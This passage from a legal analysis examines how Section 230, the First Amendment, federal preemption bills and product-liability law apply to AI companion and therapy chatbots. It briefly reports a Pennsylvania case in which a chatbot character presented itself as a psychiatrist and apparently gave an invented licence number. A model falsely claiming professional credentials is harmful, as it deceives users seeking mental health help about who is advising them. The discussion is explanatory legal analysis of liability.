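A law requiring warnings about danger is harder to defend in court than one requiring notices that tell most users little new, because companies can dispute the science behind the warnings. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a Texas rule that made pornographic websites display health warnings, partly because the claims in them were controversial. A state that wanted companions to warn of psychological dependence would need solid research to support the wording.

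### Section 230 and text that the model writes

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts dangerous advice on a forum, an injured reader can generally sue the person who posted it but not the forum. Congress passed the law in 1996, partly so that websites could moderate what users posted without becoming liable for all of it.

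Section 230's protection fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model composes the replies. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A model that writes a new message about one user's depression does much more than display someone else's message, although a company could argue that its model only rearranges other people's writing or that the user's prompts produced the reply. At the 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry would fall outside the protection, but his remark was not a ruling.

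The company's two defences also conflict. If it claims the chatbot's replies as its own speech to gain First Amendment protection, it can hardly argue under Section 230 that somebody else provided them. The listeners' rights argument avoids this conflict, which may be one reason Character Technologies chose it. In Calvert's account of the company's motion in *Garcia*, the main arguments concern free speech and product liability, not Section 230. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots, but no appeals court appears to have decided the issue.

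The user who created "Emilie", the psychiatrist character in the Pennsylvania case, presumably wrote the profile that called it a "Doctor of psychiatry". Section 230 may protect Character Technologies from liability for displaying those words, and it applies to civil suits by states as well as by individuals. This protection could weaken the Board's argument about professional titles. Section 230 would not help the company much with the false licence number if the model invented it.

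A creator's instructions are harder to classify. If a creator told a character to claim a licence, both the creator and the model would have contributed to the claim. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection for content that it helps to make unlawful. The company could say that its model merely followed the instruction. A plaintiff could reply that the model determined the wording and timing of the claim, and that the company could have blocked such claims whoever requested them.

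Section 230 may not bar a claim about a product's design, even where it covers some of the text. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. Section 230 did not bar the claim because it concerned the feature's design rather than anything users had posted.

Section 230 has also become less useful for ending federal cases early in West Coast states. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a judge rejects a Section 230 defence (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). Cope, who writes for the digital rights group EFF, criticises the ruling because it will force services to fight expensive lawsuits for longer. A chatbot company that lost on this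 defence in a California federal court would usually have to go through discovery before it could appeal.

### The executive order and the bills in Congress

A president cannot cancel state laws alone. President Trump's December 2025 executive order instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' federal broadband funding, and called for legislation to replace state rules other than child-safety laws. The order also asked the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state rules about AI output, and the FTC's July 2026 proposal appears to be a response. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have blocked an AI therapy or companion law because of the order.

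Congress has the power to override these laws but has not used it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). For three years, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

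The draft does not appear to have become law, and any bill Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard.

The quoted wording would probably not affect most of the therapy and companion laws. Illinois regulates who may offer therapy and New York regulates what a companion's operator must display, and neither law targets how a company develops a model. Nevada's ban on systems "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care comes closer to doing so.

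Negligence law is even less likely to count as a law "targeting" AI development, since it applies to everyone and is far older than AI. A company could still argue that a verdict about how it trained its model has the same effect as a regulation. The Supreme Court has decided such arguments mainly on the wording of each federal statute. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a federal ban on state "requirements" about cigarette advertising blocked some claims for damages. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal ban on a state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not block a claim that an engine should have had a propeller guard. Congress could remove the doubt by stating in the bill that injured people can still sue.

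The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would add to these claims by treating AI systems as products and letting injured people sue developers in federal court. The bill does not appear to have passed.
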